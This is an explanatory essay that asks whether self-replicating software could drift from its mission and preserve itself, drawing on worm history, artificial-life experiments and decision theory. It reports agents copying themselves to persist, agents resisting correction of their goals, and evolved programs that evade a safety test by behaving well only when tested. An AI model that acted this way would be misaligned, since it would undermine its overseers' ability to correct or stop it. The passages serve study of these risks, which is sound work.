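# Could self-replicating software become autonomous, preserve itself and abandon its original mission?

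## What exactly is being claimed?

Self-replicating software makes working copies of itself that run separately from the original. Computer worms and viruses are familiar examples. The claim is that such a program, if it can also learn and extend its own knowledge, might drift from the job its makers gave it and end up working to preserve itself.

The question covers several different claims. Centauri Dreams' *Future AI* (2019), an essay on interstellar probes, asks whether a probe that can improve and copy itself might alter itself enough to endanger its mission. eWeek's *AI Goes Rogue?* is a trade-press report on Chinese experiments with AI systems, in which the researchers warn that programs that copy themselves to avoid shutdown could lead to an "uncontrolled population of AIs". The forum post *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* predicts that somebody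 will eventually build an agent that earns more online than it costs to run, and asks what would happen to the surplus. Such an agent would not need to rewrite itself or avoid shutdown. Separating these claims requires a few terms.

### Programs, processes and agents

A program is a list of instructions, usually with some data attached. The Arpaci-Dusseaus' *The Abstraction* (2019), a textbook chapter on operating systems, calls it "a lifeless thing" that sits on the disk. The hardware is the physical machine, including its processor, memory, disk and network connection. The operating system, such as Windows or Linux, is the software that manages the machine. To start a program, it loads the instructions from disk into memory, sets aside more memory for the program to work in, and has the processor start at the first instruction. The running program is called a process. The operating system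 divides the processor's time among many processes, pausing one and resuming another, and it can end a process by force.

Self-replication therefore requires two steps. Something has to duplicate the file, and something has to start the duplicate, which is otherwise only a backup. The duplicate needs a host to run on, meaning a computer with its operating system.

An agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Many current agents are built around a language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue a piece of writing. What it learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Weights on a disk do nothing by themselves. Ordinary software called a scaffold passes the model's output to the host as commands, feeds back the results, keeps notes and repeats the process. *The 2026 Singapore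 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier generative models by their ability to take actions that directly affect connected systems.

A worm can be one small file, but a language-model agent that copies itself completely has to move both its scaffold, which is small, and its weights, which can be enormous. It then has to find a host powerful enough to run them. If the model runs on a company's servers and the agent reaches it only over the internet, the agent can duplicate its scaffold, but every duplicate still depends on the weights on those servers. An open-weight model removes this dependence because anyone can download and run its weights. Bengio and colleagues put such models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability.

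A program's mission is what the people who built or launched it intended it to do. The code may match that intention well or badly from the first day.

### How a program can copy itself without infinite regress

Whether a machine can copy itself at all is an old puzzle. To build a duplicate, it needs a description of itself. But the description is part of the machine, so it would have to contain a description of the description, and so on without end. Moshe Sipper and James Reggia, in Scientific American's *Go Forth and Replicate*, compare this to an architect whose perfect blueprint of her own studio must include the blueprint lying on the table.

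Programmers meet the puzzle when they try to write a program that prints its own text. Ben Lynn's web essay *Quines* shows how the obvious attempts fail. A command to print the word "myself" prints only that word. A second command that prints the whole first command outputs the first program, which is shorter than the one that ran. Adding more layers does not help, because the output is always one layer short.

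The mathematician John von Neumann found the way out in the late 1940s. In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* he imagines a reservoir full of loose machine parts, and in it a machine with three components:

- A, a constructor, which builds any machine whose description it receives;
- B, a copier, which duplicates any description without interpreting it;
- C, a control, which first has A build the machine described, then has B duplicate the description, puts the duplicate into the new machine, and turns it loose.

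Call the three together D. Now write a description of D, call it I_D, and insert it into D. The result is the self-reproducing machine:

E = D + I_D, where D = A + B + C

When E runs, A reads I_D and builds a second D. B copies I_D, and C inserts the copy into the second D, which makes it a second E. I_D describes only D and does not have to describe itself, so the regress never starts. The machine uses I_D twice, first as instructions to follow and then as material to copy without interpreting it. Cells use DNA in the same two ways, and Sipper and Reggia point out that von Neumann drew the distinction several years before molecular biologists did.

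The same trick fits into two lines of the programming language Python. Arbital's *Quine*, an encyclopedia entry on self-printing programs, gives this example by Nate Soares:

```
template = 'template = {hole}\nprint(template.format(hole=repr(template)))'
print(template.format(hole=repr(template)))
```

The first line stores a piece of text, with a gap marked {hole}, under the name "template". The second line fills the gap with that same text in quotation marks and prints the result, which matches the two lines above character for character. In Lynn's account of such programs, printing corresponds to von Neumann's constructor and quoting to his copier. The program never reads its own file, and nothing in it resembles self-knowledge. It is only half a replicator in the sense used here, because it prints a copy but does not start it.

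Computer viruses often copy themselves without any clever construction. As Lynn notes, they read their own instructions from the memory into which the host has loaded them. The regress was therefore never much of a practical barrier, and von Neumann's construction is more useful for showing where change can enter. He added an extra machine, F, to the description, so that the system reproduces itself and also builds F. An arbitrary change to the description as a whole is usually fatal, but if the change is confined to the F part, the system still copies itself as well as before and builds a different machine, F′.

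If F is the useful work the makers wanted, a replicator can lose its mission and still copy itself, without learning or wanting anything. This shows only that such a loss is logically possible. Von Neumann did not estimate how often it would happen, and ordinary computers copy files with very few errors.

### The argument in numbered premises

Put in order, the worry comes to four premises and a conclusion.

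1. Software can copy itself unaided.
2. Software can learn, so that what it has met changes what it later does.
3. Learning can change what the software pursues, as well as how skilfully it pursues it.
4. Its goals, or selection among its copies, favour staying in existence.
5. So it may come to serve aims that no operator set, and be hard to stop.

These premises are largely independent, so meeting one does not necessarily bring the next closer. Premise 1, for example, can hold without any drift. In the 1990s Sipper and two colleagues designed a pattern on a simulated grid that copies itself and can also run any program a general-purpose computer can run. Its main limitation, according to Sipper and Reggia, is that the program passes unchanged from parent to child, so every copy carries out the same instructions. Historians of the subject make similar distinctions. *From Idea to Reality*,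 a chapter on the self-reproducing machines of the mid-20th century, sorts them into "standard-replicators", "evo-replicators", whose lines of descent can evolve, and "maker-replicators", which also manufacture other things.

A spam filter satisfies premise 2 without premise 1, because it learns from the messages its users mark but never copies itself. Premise 2 also covers more than one kind of learning. A language model learns in the full sense during training, when its weights change. Afterwards the weights usually stay fixed, and an agent "learns" mainly by writing notes that its scaffold adds to its input later. Whether these notes can change an agent's goals, or only its knowledge, is a separate question from whether training can change its goals.

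The claim depends most on premise 3, which can also be true without the others. If a program's goal changes, the new goal might give it no reason to go on existing, as with closing every task as fast as possible. That failure might be expensive, but it would be short-lived.

Premise 4 joins two different mechanisms with an "or". The first requires an agent with goals, but no copying. An agent with a long task has a reason to still be running when the task comes due, so it may adopt staying in operation as an instrumental goal, one it pursues because it helps with something else. The second mechanism is selection among copies that vary. If some differences help a copy to last or spread, later copies will mostly descend from those that had them, even if no copy has goals or learns anything. Both mechanisms can produce self-preservation, meaning any behaviour that keeps a program or its copies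 running, whatever the cause. An observer who sees only the behaviour cannot tell which mechanism produced it, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

The conclusion also has two parts: the software is hard to stop, and it pursues an aim nobody set. A plain worm can be very hard to stop while doing exactly what its author wrote it to do, and an agent on a single locked-down machine can pursue an aim nobody set even though an operator can end it with one command. The alarming case needs both parts in the same program, with the new aim surviving any attempts to correct it and the copies finding hosts to run on. That case doesn't follow just because each of premises 1 to 4 is true of some software. The conclusion says only that the outcome "may" happen, which is fairly easy to grant. For the argument to be a reason to expect the outcome, or to plan for it, it needs evidence about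 how often the premises all hold at once.

People usually raise two objections to the argument. The first is that a program is only information, which has no aims of its own. The second is that a program cannot run without hardware and an operating system, which people own and can switch off. If the first objection succeeds, it removes premises 3 and 4, or at least the part of premise 4 about goals, but it does not affect selection among copies. The second bears on the word "unaided" in premise 1 and on "hard to stop" in the conclusion. Both start from something true. The lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* explain that in self-reproduction generally, the description consists of symbols, but some physical structure must implement it.

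### Four ways of leaving a mission

"Abandoning the original mission" can also mean several things. In the mildest sense, the program is orphaned, which means it keeps running unchanged after its operators have lost or given up control of it. An example is a worm that keeps looking for new machines after its author can no longer command it. It is odd to say that such a program abandoned its mission, because it is still doing what it did before its operators lost or gave up control.

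A program may also have learned the wrong goal from the start. In goal misgeneralisation, it learns a goal that fits the training cases but differs from the intended one elsewhere. The mismatch exists at launch and appears only in new circumstances, so the goal has not drifted. Developers can also build in a skewed goal through their own choices. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a hazard analysis of AI systems, describes a hypothetical agent that flags conversations so that threats are not overlooked. One fault it lists is that developers trained the agent to value privacy highly, which could conflict with flagging.

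The original claim describes goal drift, a change over time in what an agent, or a line of its copies, actually pursues. The goal is right, or nearly right, at first and changes later. The same hazard analysis includes a case in which the agent has developed a separate goal of increasing its own learning by drawing on the internet and on agents deployed in other systems. This closely resembles the self-extending program in the opening claim, but the analysis lists it as a possible failure and does not report that it has happened.

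Finally, a program may keep its goal but pursue it by means its makers would forbid. The forum post *Self replication AI already can do it* summarises an experiment in which researchers told an agent to analyse a system update and maintain the system's persistent operation during the upgrade. The agent reasoned that it had to exist throughout the update to finish the job, and copied itself to another device. The copying served an instruction that itself asked for persistence, though press accounts of such results tend to speak of a survival instinct. The result is evidence that an agent can arrive at self-replication as an instrumental goal without anyone mentioning it, but not that the agent's original goal changed.

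From outside, all four can look like a program running somewhere it should not be and doing something its makers dislike, but they need different remedies. Stopping an orphan requires access to the computers it runs on. A wrongly learned goal calls for better training and for testing in unfamiliar conditions. A program can drift even after passing a perfect test at launch, so somebody has to keep checking it. An agent that uses forbidden means needs narrower permissions, or a goal that includes the limits its makers took for granted.

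### Witten's two kinds of autonomy

Ian Witten, a computer scientist at the University of Calgary, raised most of these ideas in an early paper, *In Search of "Autonomy"*. He asked what it would mean for a machine to be autonomous, and began with the Oxford dictionary. The university's catalogue dates the report to 1 December 1985, but a circulating copy cites a 1987 paper of his, so that copy is probably a later draft.

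Witten took two meanings of "autonomy" from the dictionary. The first is self-government, which he read as seeking goals, setting one's own goals and choosing how to pursue them. The second is organic independence, an organism's ability to maintain its own organisation in a changeable environment. Some biologists were then discussing this ability under the name autopoiesis, which means a system's continual production of the parts and boundary that make it up.

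He looked at the AI of his day to examine self-government. Douglas Lenat's program AM explored elementary mathematics by inventing concepts and deciding which ones deserved more work. When it found very few examples of equal sets, it loosened the idea to "has the same length as", a first step towards the concept of number. No one had told AM to do that. It chose its own subgoals, but the programmer set its final goal (the thing an agent pursues for its own sake), which was to maximise the "interestingness" of its concepts. AM therefore lacked self-determination, which means setting one's own final goals.

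Witten conceded that the old complaint, that a programmer merely planted the goals, still applied to the AI systems he had examined. But he quotes the anatomist J. Z. Young, according to whom particular cells in the hypothalamus fix how much water an animal's body holds, so animals literally have implanted goals too. This does not show that AM wanted anything, but it does show that "somebody or something put the goal there" cannot be the whole objection, unless one is ready to deny that animals have goals.

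Witten looked for organic independence in worms, viruses and a kind of Trojan horse that hides in a compiler (the program that translates source code into runnable form) and reinserts itself whenever someone recompiles the compiler. His main example was the worm that researchers at Xerox had run on idle office computers. It had two parts. The maintenance code found free machines and replaced any piece of the worm that died, and the application code did the work, such as running an alarm clock that didn't depend on any single machine. A programmer could replace the application code without changing the maintenance code. Von Neumann had made the same division between D and F, but the worm was working software that people had built for practical reasons. Witten found this division in the virus and the Trojan horse too.

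He thought self-replicating programs do have a goal "in some sense", namely survival, which a damaged worm exhibits by repairing itself. But he called this a weak form of goal-seeking compared with that of living things, which sense danger and act before they are damaged. He also denied that the Trojan horse was autonomous, even though it was hard to destroy, because it is a parasite on its compiler.

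In the mid-1980s, no program combined self-replication with the pursuit of more than trivial goals. Witten's explanation was that AI researchers and systems programmers worked separately, and nobody had tried to build a program that did both. He thought the combination was inevitable and ended by asking what would result. A language model whose scaffold lets it control a networked computer could potentially do both.

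## Can software outlive or change its purpose just by copying itself?

A worm that carries the same instructions to every host learns nothing from the machines it infects, which makes it the simplest case to test. It could still depart from its mission in two ways. It could keep running after the mission has ended or its operators have left, as worms on real networks have done. Copying errors could also alter its instructions, and the altered versions that spread best could crowd out the rest, though the evidence for this comes mostly from artificial worlds that researchers designed for evolution.

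### Three worms that escaped their makers' plans

The first programs called worms ran at Xerox's Palo Alto research centre in the late 1970s. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes a network of more than 100 computers, many of them idle at night. Each piece of a worm, called a segment, ran on a different machine and kept a list of all the others. The segments exchanged regular status reports. If one stopped reporting for long enough, the others removed it from their lists, and one of them searched for a replacement. It went through the network addresses in order, checking whether each machine was idle. When it found an idle machine, it sent a request to restart over the network and supplied a copy of the worm as the program to load. This worked only if the machine accepted the request, because nothing on this network could take control of a computer that was running something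 else.

Witten admired the separation between this maintenance code and the useful work on top of it. Shoch and Hupp deliberately gave their first worm no useful work, only the task of keeping itself running. They called it the "existential worm" and wrote that its "sole purpose in life is to stay alive". Users rarely reclaimed their machines at night, so they added a timer that made each segment expire after a random interval, which gave the worm more losses to repair.

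One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines, and in the morning they found that dozens of computers had crashed. When someone restarted one, it briefly ran its usual memory test before the worm loaded itself and crashed the machine again. Some of the computers were in locked rooms, so nobody could walk round and switch everything off. Shoch and Hupp had built in an emergency stop, a special message that made every running worm quit. It stopped the worm, but 100 machines around the building had already crashed.

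They guessed that a copy of the program had become corrupted on its way between machines, so that its start-up code no longer ran properly. That would explain the pattern, because a segment needs its start-up code only on arrival. An established segment could keep running normally while sending out copies that crashed. If they were right, the worm had undergone something like a mutation, and the mutated version did widespread damage but could not establish a single healthy segment.

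Other worms at Xerox grew out of control with no error in the code. If a worm has two segments at opposite ends of a cable and somebody disconnects the cable in the middle, each segment stops receiving reports from the other and starts a new segment to replace it. When the cable is reconnected, there are two worms of two segments each. The remedies were more checking between segments, a rule that a segment should shut itself down if it kept having trouble receiving reports, and a separate program that monitored the network and could shrink or stop a worm that grew too large. After the test period, the worms ran reliably until somebody stopped them, one for over a month.

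*United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit ruling that upheld Robert Tappan Morris's conviction, describes the worm he wrote in 1988 as a graduate student at Cornell. He wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security with a program that would spread widely, use little computing time and attract no attention. Several copies on one machine would slow it down and reveal the worm, so each new copy first checked whether the machine already had one. But an administrator could block the worm by making a clean machine falsely report that it had a copy. Morris therefore programmed the worm to install itself anyway every seventh time it received that response.

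Morris underestimated how often the worm would check a machine that already had a copy. To make the worm harder to kill, he had programmed it to install another copy in one of every seven such cases, so 70 checks would add ten copies to a machine. He also expected machines to be switched off every week or two, which would end any copies running on them, but the copies built up much faster than that and defeated his plan to keep the worm inconspicuous.

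*With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) also describes timing errors in the worm's check for other copies. If several copies reached a clean machine within a few seconds of each other, most of them failed the check in a way that exempted them from all later ones. Even a copy that was due to quit only set a marker, then made a long series of attempts to break into other machines before it stopped. The overload also led people to notice the worm and fight it.

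*A Failure to Learn from the Past* (Spafford, 2003) cites estimates that the Morris worm reached 3,000 to 6,000 machines, or 5 to 10 per cent of the internet at the time. Morris and a friend sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. The worm was plainly not doing what Morris had meant it to do, but every copy was following the instructions he had written. The mismatch was there at launch and did not develop as the worm copied itself.

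PlugX is a better example of a program outliving its operators. This remote-access program lets whoever controls it read files and run commands on other people's computers. According to SecurityWeek's *Self-Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses*, it dates from 2008, and in 2020 the China-linked group Mustang Panda released a version that copies itself onto USB flash drives. The group probably wanted to take files from computers with no internet connection. An infected computer that does have a connection contacts a server at a fixed address and waits for commands.

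In September 2023 two researchers at the French security company Sekoia noticed that one of these addresses was no longer in use and took it over for $7. Aimé and Meslay (2024) report in *Unplugging PlugX* that infected machines were soon sending them about 1,000 requests a second. Over six months, requests came from more than 2.5 million internet addresses in over 170 countries, with 90,000 to 100,000 addresses on a typical day. The number of infected computers may differ, since several can share an address and one can use several in turn. SecurityWeek reports Sekoia's view that the worm spread too widely for its operators to manage from the server, and that they probably abandoned the server as a result.

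This closely fits the definition of an orphaned program. The worm kept infecting flash drives and copying files into hidden folders on them, even though its operators had stopped collecting those files, at least on this server. Aimé and Meslay still listed the worm's real purpose among their unanswered questions.

The worm did not resist removal. It contained a command to delete itself, which it would run for anyone who held the address. But deleting the worm from a computer left it on the flash drives, ready to infect the next machine. A more thorough method could also clean a drive, but only if the drive was plugged in at the time, and it meant altering files on strangers' computers. Sekoia let national authorities decide whether to do this. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports clean-ups in ten countries, which sent 59,475 disinfection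 messages to 5,539 addresses. In the United States, the Justice Department announced in January 2025 that the FBI had deleted the worm from about 4,258 computers and networks under nine court warrants. These numbers are modest compared with the daily traffic Sekoia had seen, though the units differ. Aimé and Meslay called the worm "nearly unstoppable" because of the way it travels.

PlugX kept its old instructions throughout, but anyone who bought the address could have given it a new purpose in an afternoon by sending commands to every machine that reported there. Worms like this one would get a new mission most quickly from another person.

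### What evolution would need

Software's purpose could also change through natural selection, without anyone changing it. For this to happen, programs must copy themselves, they must differ in ways their copies inherit, and some of those differences must affect how many copies a program leaves.

The idea that software could change as it copies itself is about as old as the computer virus. Spafford quotes Fred Cohen, who defined the term in the early 1980s, as saying that a virus inserts "a possibly evolved copy of itself" into other programs. As a program evolves, it might lose the part that does useful work, which von Neumann called F. If F takes up time or memory, a program that loses it may even copy itself faster.

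Suppose one program in a million has stopped doing its useful work and therefore leaves 10 per cent more copies per generation than the others. The ratio of these programs to the others then grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. The two kinds reach equal numbers when this ratio has grown a million-fold, which takes ln(1,000,000)/ln(1.1), or about 145 generations, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a program that copies itself once an hour, that is about six days. The result depends on the useful work using resources that could otherwise go to copying, and on nobody deleting the programs that fail to do it.

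Variation also has to stay within limits. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out an upper limit in the 1970s for self-copying molecules, and the same reasoning applies to programs. Let a program have L instructions, and let each be miscopied with probability u. The chance that a whole copy comes out intact is

(1 − u)^L, which is close to e^(−uL) when u is small.

Now suppose an intact program leaves s times as many copies as a damaged one. Intact programs hold their own only if this advantage makes up for the copies they lose to error:

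s × e^(−uL) > 1, and therefore L < ln(s)/u

This limit is called the error threshold. With a twofold advantage (s = 2) and one error per thousand instructions (u = 0.001), the longest program that selection can maintain has about 690 instructions. At 1,000 instructions, only 37 per cent of copies are intact. Multiplying 0.37 by the twofold advantage gives 0.74, which is less than 1, so intact programs become rarer relative to damaged ones in every generation until the original design is lost.

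For simplicity, the formula treats every error as equally harmful and leaves out the chance that a later error will repair an earlier one. Programs with many instructions that can change harmlessly will tolerate a higher error rate. The formula still shows why random change suits short programs. For a program of a million instructions, again with s = 2, the error rate must stay below about seven in ten million.

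### Evolution in artificial worlds

The biologist Thomas Ray met all three conditions in 1991 with Tierra, a simulated computer that he started with a single self-copying program of 80 instructions. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), which reviews this line of work, describes how the program's descendants competed for processor time and memory, mutated, and developed forms of symbiosis and parasitism. The best-known parasites had only 45 instructions. They had lost their copying instructions and ran those of neighbouring programs instead.

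For a program of 80 instructions and s = 2, the error threshold is about one error in every 115 instructions, so the program can tolerate plenty of mutation. Ray also designed Tierra's instruction set so that a program would often still work after a random change, because such changes are much more likely to break ordinary machine code.

Selection took this kind of simplification so far that the parasites lost even their copying code and used another program's instead. But Tierra is weak evidence about whether software would abandon its mission, because Ray's first program had no job apart from copying itself, and its descendants only evolved new ways to do that.

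A case from Avida, a later system in the same tradition, is closer to the worry. Programs in Avida earn extra processor time by doing small calculations, which lets them copy themselves faster. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of researchers' anecdotes by Joel Lehman and colleagues, describes how Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, wanted to stop evolution from producing faster replicators. Whenever a program mutated, his system ran the mutant alone in a test environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent.

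Replication speeds rose anyway. The inputs in the test environment differed from those in the main one, and some programs had evolved not to copy themselves when they received the test inputs. They passed the test and then copied quickly outside it. After Ofria made the inputs match, programs evolved to do the rewarded calculations only some of the time, more or less at random, so some fast copiers still passed the test.

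No individual program learned to play dead, and none represented the test as a test. Ofria's filter removed the fast copiers that copied quickly during the test and left those that happened not to. Behaviour that looks like concealment can therefore arise without intention when a filter measures one thing and reward depends on another. The experiment also shows that checking every new copy can fail to keep a population doing what its designer wants. Ofria was able to find out why because his population was small and simple.

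In Tierra, a person had to write the first replicator. In *Computational Life* (2024), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested whether one could arise from random code. Their main set-up began with a population of short random programs in a very simple language. They repeatedly joined two programs end to end, ran the pair as a single program that could overwrite any part of itself, and then separated the halves. Self-replicators tended to arise even though the researchers set no target and rewarded nothing. In some runs this happened without any background mutation, because the programs rewrote each other as they ran. In an earlier experiment, which *Self-replication and Computational Universality* also describes, John Koza found self-replicating Lisp programs by random search.

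These results weaken the objection that a replicator always needs an author who intended to create it. They give less support to the claim that software can abandon its original mission, because a random string has no mission to begin with. The conditions are also unusually favourable to replication. In *Computational Life*, every program can overwrite its partner. On an ordinary computer, the operating system prevents one process from writing into another's memory, and the processor never runs a stray fragment of code.

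### Why ordinary worms hardly evolve

Real software fails mainly on the second condition, variation. Computers copy files almost perfectly. Networks attach a checksum, a number calculated from the data, to each piece they send, and the receiver discards pieces that do not match. Suppose one wrong bit in every 10^15 still gets through. A one-megabyte worm has about 8 million bits, so about one copy in 125 million would be altered. PlugX contacted Sekoia's server from 2.5 million addresses. Even if a worm of this size made ten copies for every such address, it would most likely produce no altered copies.

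Many of the rare copying errors would have no effect, and many others would stop the program from running, as may have happened at Xerox. Very few would make it spread better. Some virus writers deliberately make a program encrypt or rearrange itself differently in each copy so that security software cannot recognise it, but they design these changes to leave its behaviour the same.

Raising the error rate would not help random evolution much. At one error per thousand instructions, a program of 100,000 instructions would collect about 100 errors in every copy, and practically no copy would come out intact. Ordinary computers make so few errors that they produce little variation for random evolution, and error rates high enough to produce more would break long programs.

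Artificial-life researchers have long tried to build systems with open-ended evolution, in which new kinds of behaviour keep appearing, but evolution in these systems has tended to level off. Tierra and systems like it have typically produced a burst of novelty and then mostly variations on it. *Computational Life* reports that increasingly complex dynamics continue to emerge after the first replicators, which is some evidence that evolution need not level off. But more complex copying is still far from anything that resembles an aim.

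Malware has nevertheless changed enormously over the decades, and people made the changes. PlugX could not originally spread by itself. It became a worm because somebody wrote a version that could infect flash drives. Eichin and Rochlis say that the MIT and Berkeley teams that analysed Morris's program in 1988 kept their reconstructed code private because somebody could easily modify it and release "a damaging mutated strain".

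### When the changes are no longer random

Agents can now do some of what those programmers did. An agent built on a language model can edit its own scaffold or notes and pass the edited version on to a copy. Biologists would call this Lamarckian, after the naturalist who thought that animals pass on traits they acquire during life. This kind of editing removes much of the obstacle posed by the error threshold. An agent that understands the code can change a hundred instructions together, test the result and discard the versions that fail, so a long program can change a great deal and still work.

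An invented example shows how copying might shift a purpose. Some agents do bookkeeping for small firms, pay for their own hosting from their earnings, and copy themselves and their notes when they have money to spare. One nearly loses its host over a late payment and writes a note to renew the hosting before starting any work. Its copies inherit the note. Agents without such a note occasionally let their hosting lapse and are shut down, so after many generations most of the survivors carry it, along with others about cutting costs and finding cheaper hosts. The population now attends to survival before bookkeeping, although nobody made survival the aim and no agent adopted it as one.

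Two things make this outcome less likely. The notes are readable, so an operator who looks can delete them. Changes an agent makes on purpose are also likely to serve whatever it is already pursuing. A bookkeeping agent that tests its revisions will test whether they keep good books. Unlike random mutation, directed variation can therefore protect a mission as well as erode it. Selection matters most where nobody checks whether the agents still do their original job and where they can stay funded without doing it.

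In the broadest version of the argument, people do the copying, so no program has to copy itself. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from the claim that natural selection acts on any systems that compete and vary. Companies and armed forces choose among AI systems, keep the ones that give them an edge and build the next generation on them. Hendrycks expects this competition to favour agents that automate human roles, deceive others and gain power. He adds that selfish species usually have an advantage over those that are altruistic towards other species.

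*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument and draws heavily on the same paper, uses "selfish" for traits that expand AI systems' influence at the expense of humans. By that definition, a system that automates a task and leaves many people without work has behaved selfishly, even if it has no notion of what a human is and did exactly what its buyer wanted. The argument can therefore be right about the direction of the whole economy without showing that any program has abandoned its mission. A system that deceives its own operator, however, has at least stopped doing what the operator meant it to do.

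In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that natural selection need not make AI systems selfish. They accept that AI development can meet the minimal definition of natural selection. But they say selection comes in degrees, and the more that intelligent planners direct it, the less it resembles the blind process that made wild animals fight for themselves. They compare AI development to domestication. Breeders who selected for docility got docile animals, and developers and customers who select AI systems for obedience could likewise get obedient ones, even in a ruthless market. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that competition among AI systems could be very dangerous if the systems went feral, reproducing by themselves with no human supervision.

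The comparison with domestication is a good reply to the claim that selection in itself breeds selfishness, but it is less reassuring about traits that breeders cannot see. Breeders can see that a dog bites, whereas Ofria's programs behaved well in exactly the conditions in which he examined them. A developer who keeps the systems that pass a safety test is selecting for passing the test, which is the same as selecting for safety only if the test is a good one. Hendrycks's proposals reflect this to some extent. He wants developers to design agents' motivations carefully and constrain their actions, and he also wants institutions that encourage cooperation, so that the selection pressure itself changes.

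Karl Ulrich of the University of Pennsylvania, in a 2026 article in the journal *AI and Ethics*, thinks that some software has already begun to go feral. He calls it "digital proto-life". In his account, cloud computing lets programs replicate, shared open-source code supplies variation, and cryptocurrency payments help determine which programs thrive. He describes three scenarios, involving coding agents that modify themselves, companion chatbots that seek resources, and trading bots that operate through a legal company. None of these programs needs general intelligence. The scenarios illustrate how replication, variation and selection might combine, but they are not evidence that any population of programs has evolved this way.

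Ulrich's practical proposals do not depend on the stories coming true. One is to limit replication rates, using a measure modelled on epidemiologists' R0, the average number of new infections that each case causes at the start of an outbreak. If each copy of a program produces on average fewer than one new copy before it stops, the population dies out, whatever the program's purpose and whether or not it has changed. Using such a limit requires counting copies, which can be hard. The PlugX worm gives its victims no unique identifiers, so Sekoia could count internet addresses but not infected computers.

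## Does an agent that learns come to pursue something else?

Ordinary software is unlikely to lose its purpose through copying errors, so the original claim depends mostly on learning. A program that keeps learning will change its behavior over time. But decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, suggests that knowledge alone does not change an agent's goal, and that a capable agent would even protect its goal from change. Real systems can violate the assumptions behind this result in several ways, some of which researchers have measured.

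### Learning facts without changing goals

Decision theorists describe an agent with two functions. One, written P, gives the probability of each outcome if the agent takes a certain action, in light of the data it has seen. The other, U, is the utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how well it serves the agent's goal. The agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

Σ P(o | a, D) × U(o)

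where D is the data and the sum runs over every possible outcome o.

Suppose an agent sends out a van with ten parcels of medicine, and U counts the parcels that arrive on time. All ten do if traffic flows, but only two do if the van gets stuck. From its data, the agent estimates a 90 per cent chance that traffic will flow on the motorway and a 60 per cent chance on the back road. The motorway scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2 and the back road 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8, so the agent sends the van by the motorway. Then it learns of roadworks that cut the motorway's chance to 30 per cent. The motorway's score falls to 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4, so the agent sends the van by the back road.

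D appears only inside P, so under this rule learning can change how an agent pursues its goal but not the goal itself. The van changed its route because a probability changed, but delivering ten parcels on time is still worth ten. Similarly, if the agent discovers that overnight charging prevents breakdowns, it will start charging the van overnight, even though nobody asked it to. It would stop if charging no longer helped parcels to arrive.

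This is partly true by definition, because nothing in the rule lets data change U. Engineers can also build an agent that learns U, for instance from its operators' reactions, but then they have to fix a further rule for how those reactions count as evidence. If an agent follows the plain rule, a new goal would have to come from something other than learning facts, such as the agent editing its own code, if it can.

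### Why a capable agent would keep its goal

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a sufficiently intelligent system will generally avoid changing its goals, because it is more likely to achieve its present goal if its future versions pursue that goal too.

Suppose the parcel agent considers rewriting U to count the parcels it loads instead of the parcels that arrive on time. If it leaves U alone, it expects 10 parcels to arrive on time tomorrow. After the rewrite, it would load 50 parcels into the van and get 4 of them there on time. The rewritten U would score that day at 50, but the agent makes the decision using its present U, which gives the rewrite 4 and leaving U alone 10. It therefore rejects the rewrite. An agent that copies itself has the same reason to prefer copies that share its present U, because a copy is in effect a future version of the agent on another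 host.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains a proof of this for an agent that rewrites itself only when the rewrite is strictly better. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, dropped that restriction and worked out which conditions the argument needs. They compared three kinds of agent, each able to rewrite itself at any moment:

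- A "realistic" agent predicts how a rewrite would change its later actions, and scores the results by its present U. Everitt and colleagues proved that if such an agent starts out choosing optimally, every version it turns itself into will go on choosing optimally by the original U. It may still make harmless changes, such as running faster.
- An "ignorant" agent also uses its present U, but its predictions leave out the effect of a rewrite on its own later actions. Every rewrite therefore looks as good as none, and the agent may damage itself by accident.
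- A "hedonistic" agent scores each future moment by whatever U it will have by then. Its best move is to install a U that gives everything the top score.

If the hedonistic agent can score at most 1 per step and discounts each later step by a factor γ, the new U guarantees it a total of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. Nothing the agent could achieve in the outside world would score higher.

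Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent meant to play chess through a text interface. It finds a bug that lets it type a command setting its own utility to 1 permanently. A realistic agent works out that it would then win fewer games, so it doesn't type the command. A hedonistic agent types it and no longer has any reason to play chess. In the worst case, they write, it becomes a "survival agent" that cares only about surviving to keep collecting its score. In a milder case, it would be indifferent to shutdown. They leave open which conditions lead to each outcome.

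The survival agent is this theory's closest match to the original claim, because it abandons its mission and then works to preserve itself. But it does so because the way it scores the future was flawed from the start, and learning only reveals that flaw.

An agent that plans well and scores the future by its present goal is therefore less likely than a careless one to change that goal by choice. For such an agent, this counts against the premise that learning changes what software pursues. But the proof assumes that the agent knows which of its actions would rewrite it, and it covers only changes the agent makes to itself, not changes made by people. It also doesn't rule out other kinds of cheating, such as altering the chess program to report wins that never happened.

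An agent may also protect the wrong goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent with a badly chosen utility function U will resist attempts to correct U. If its designers intended U to improve as the agent learned, the agent may switch off that learning to keep its current U.

### When the old goal no longer makes sense

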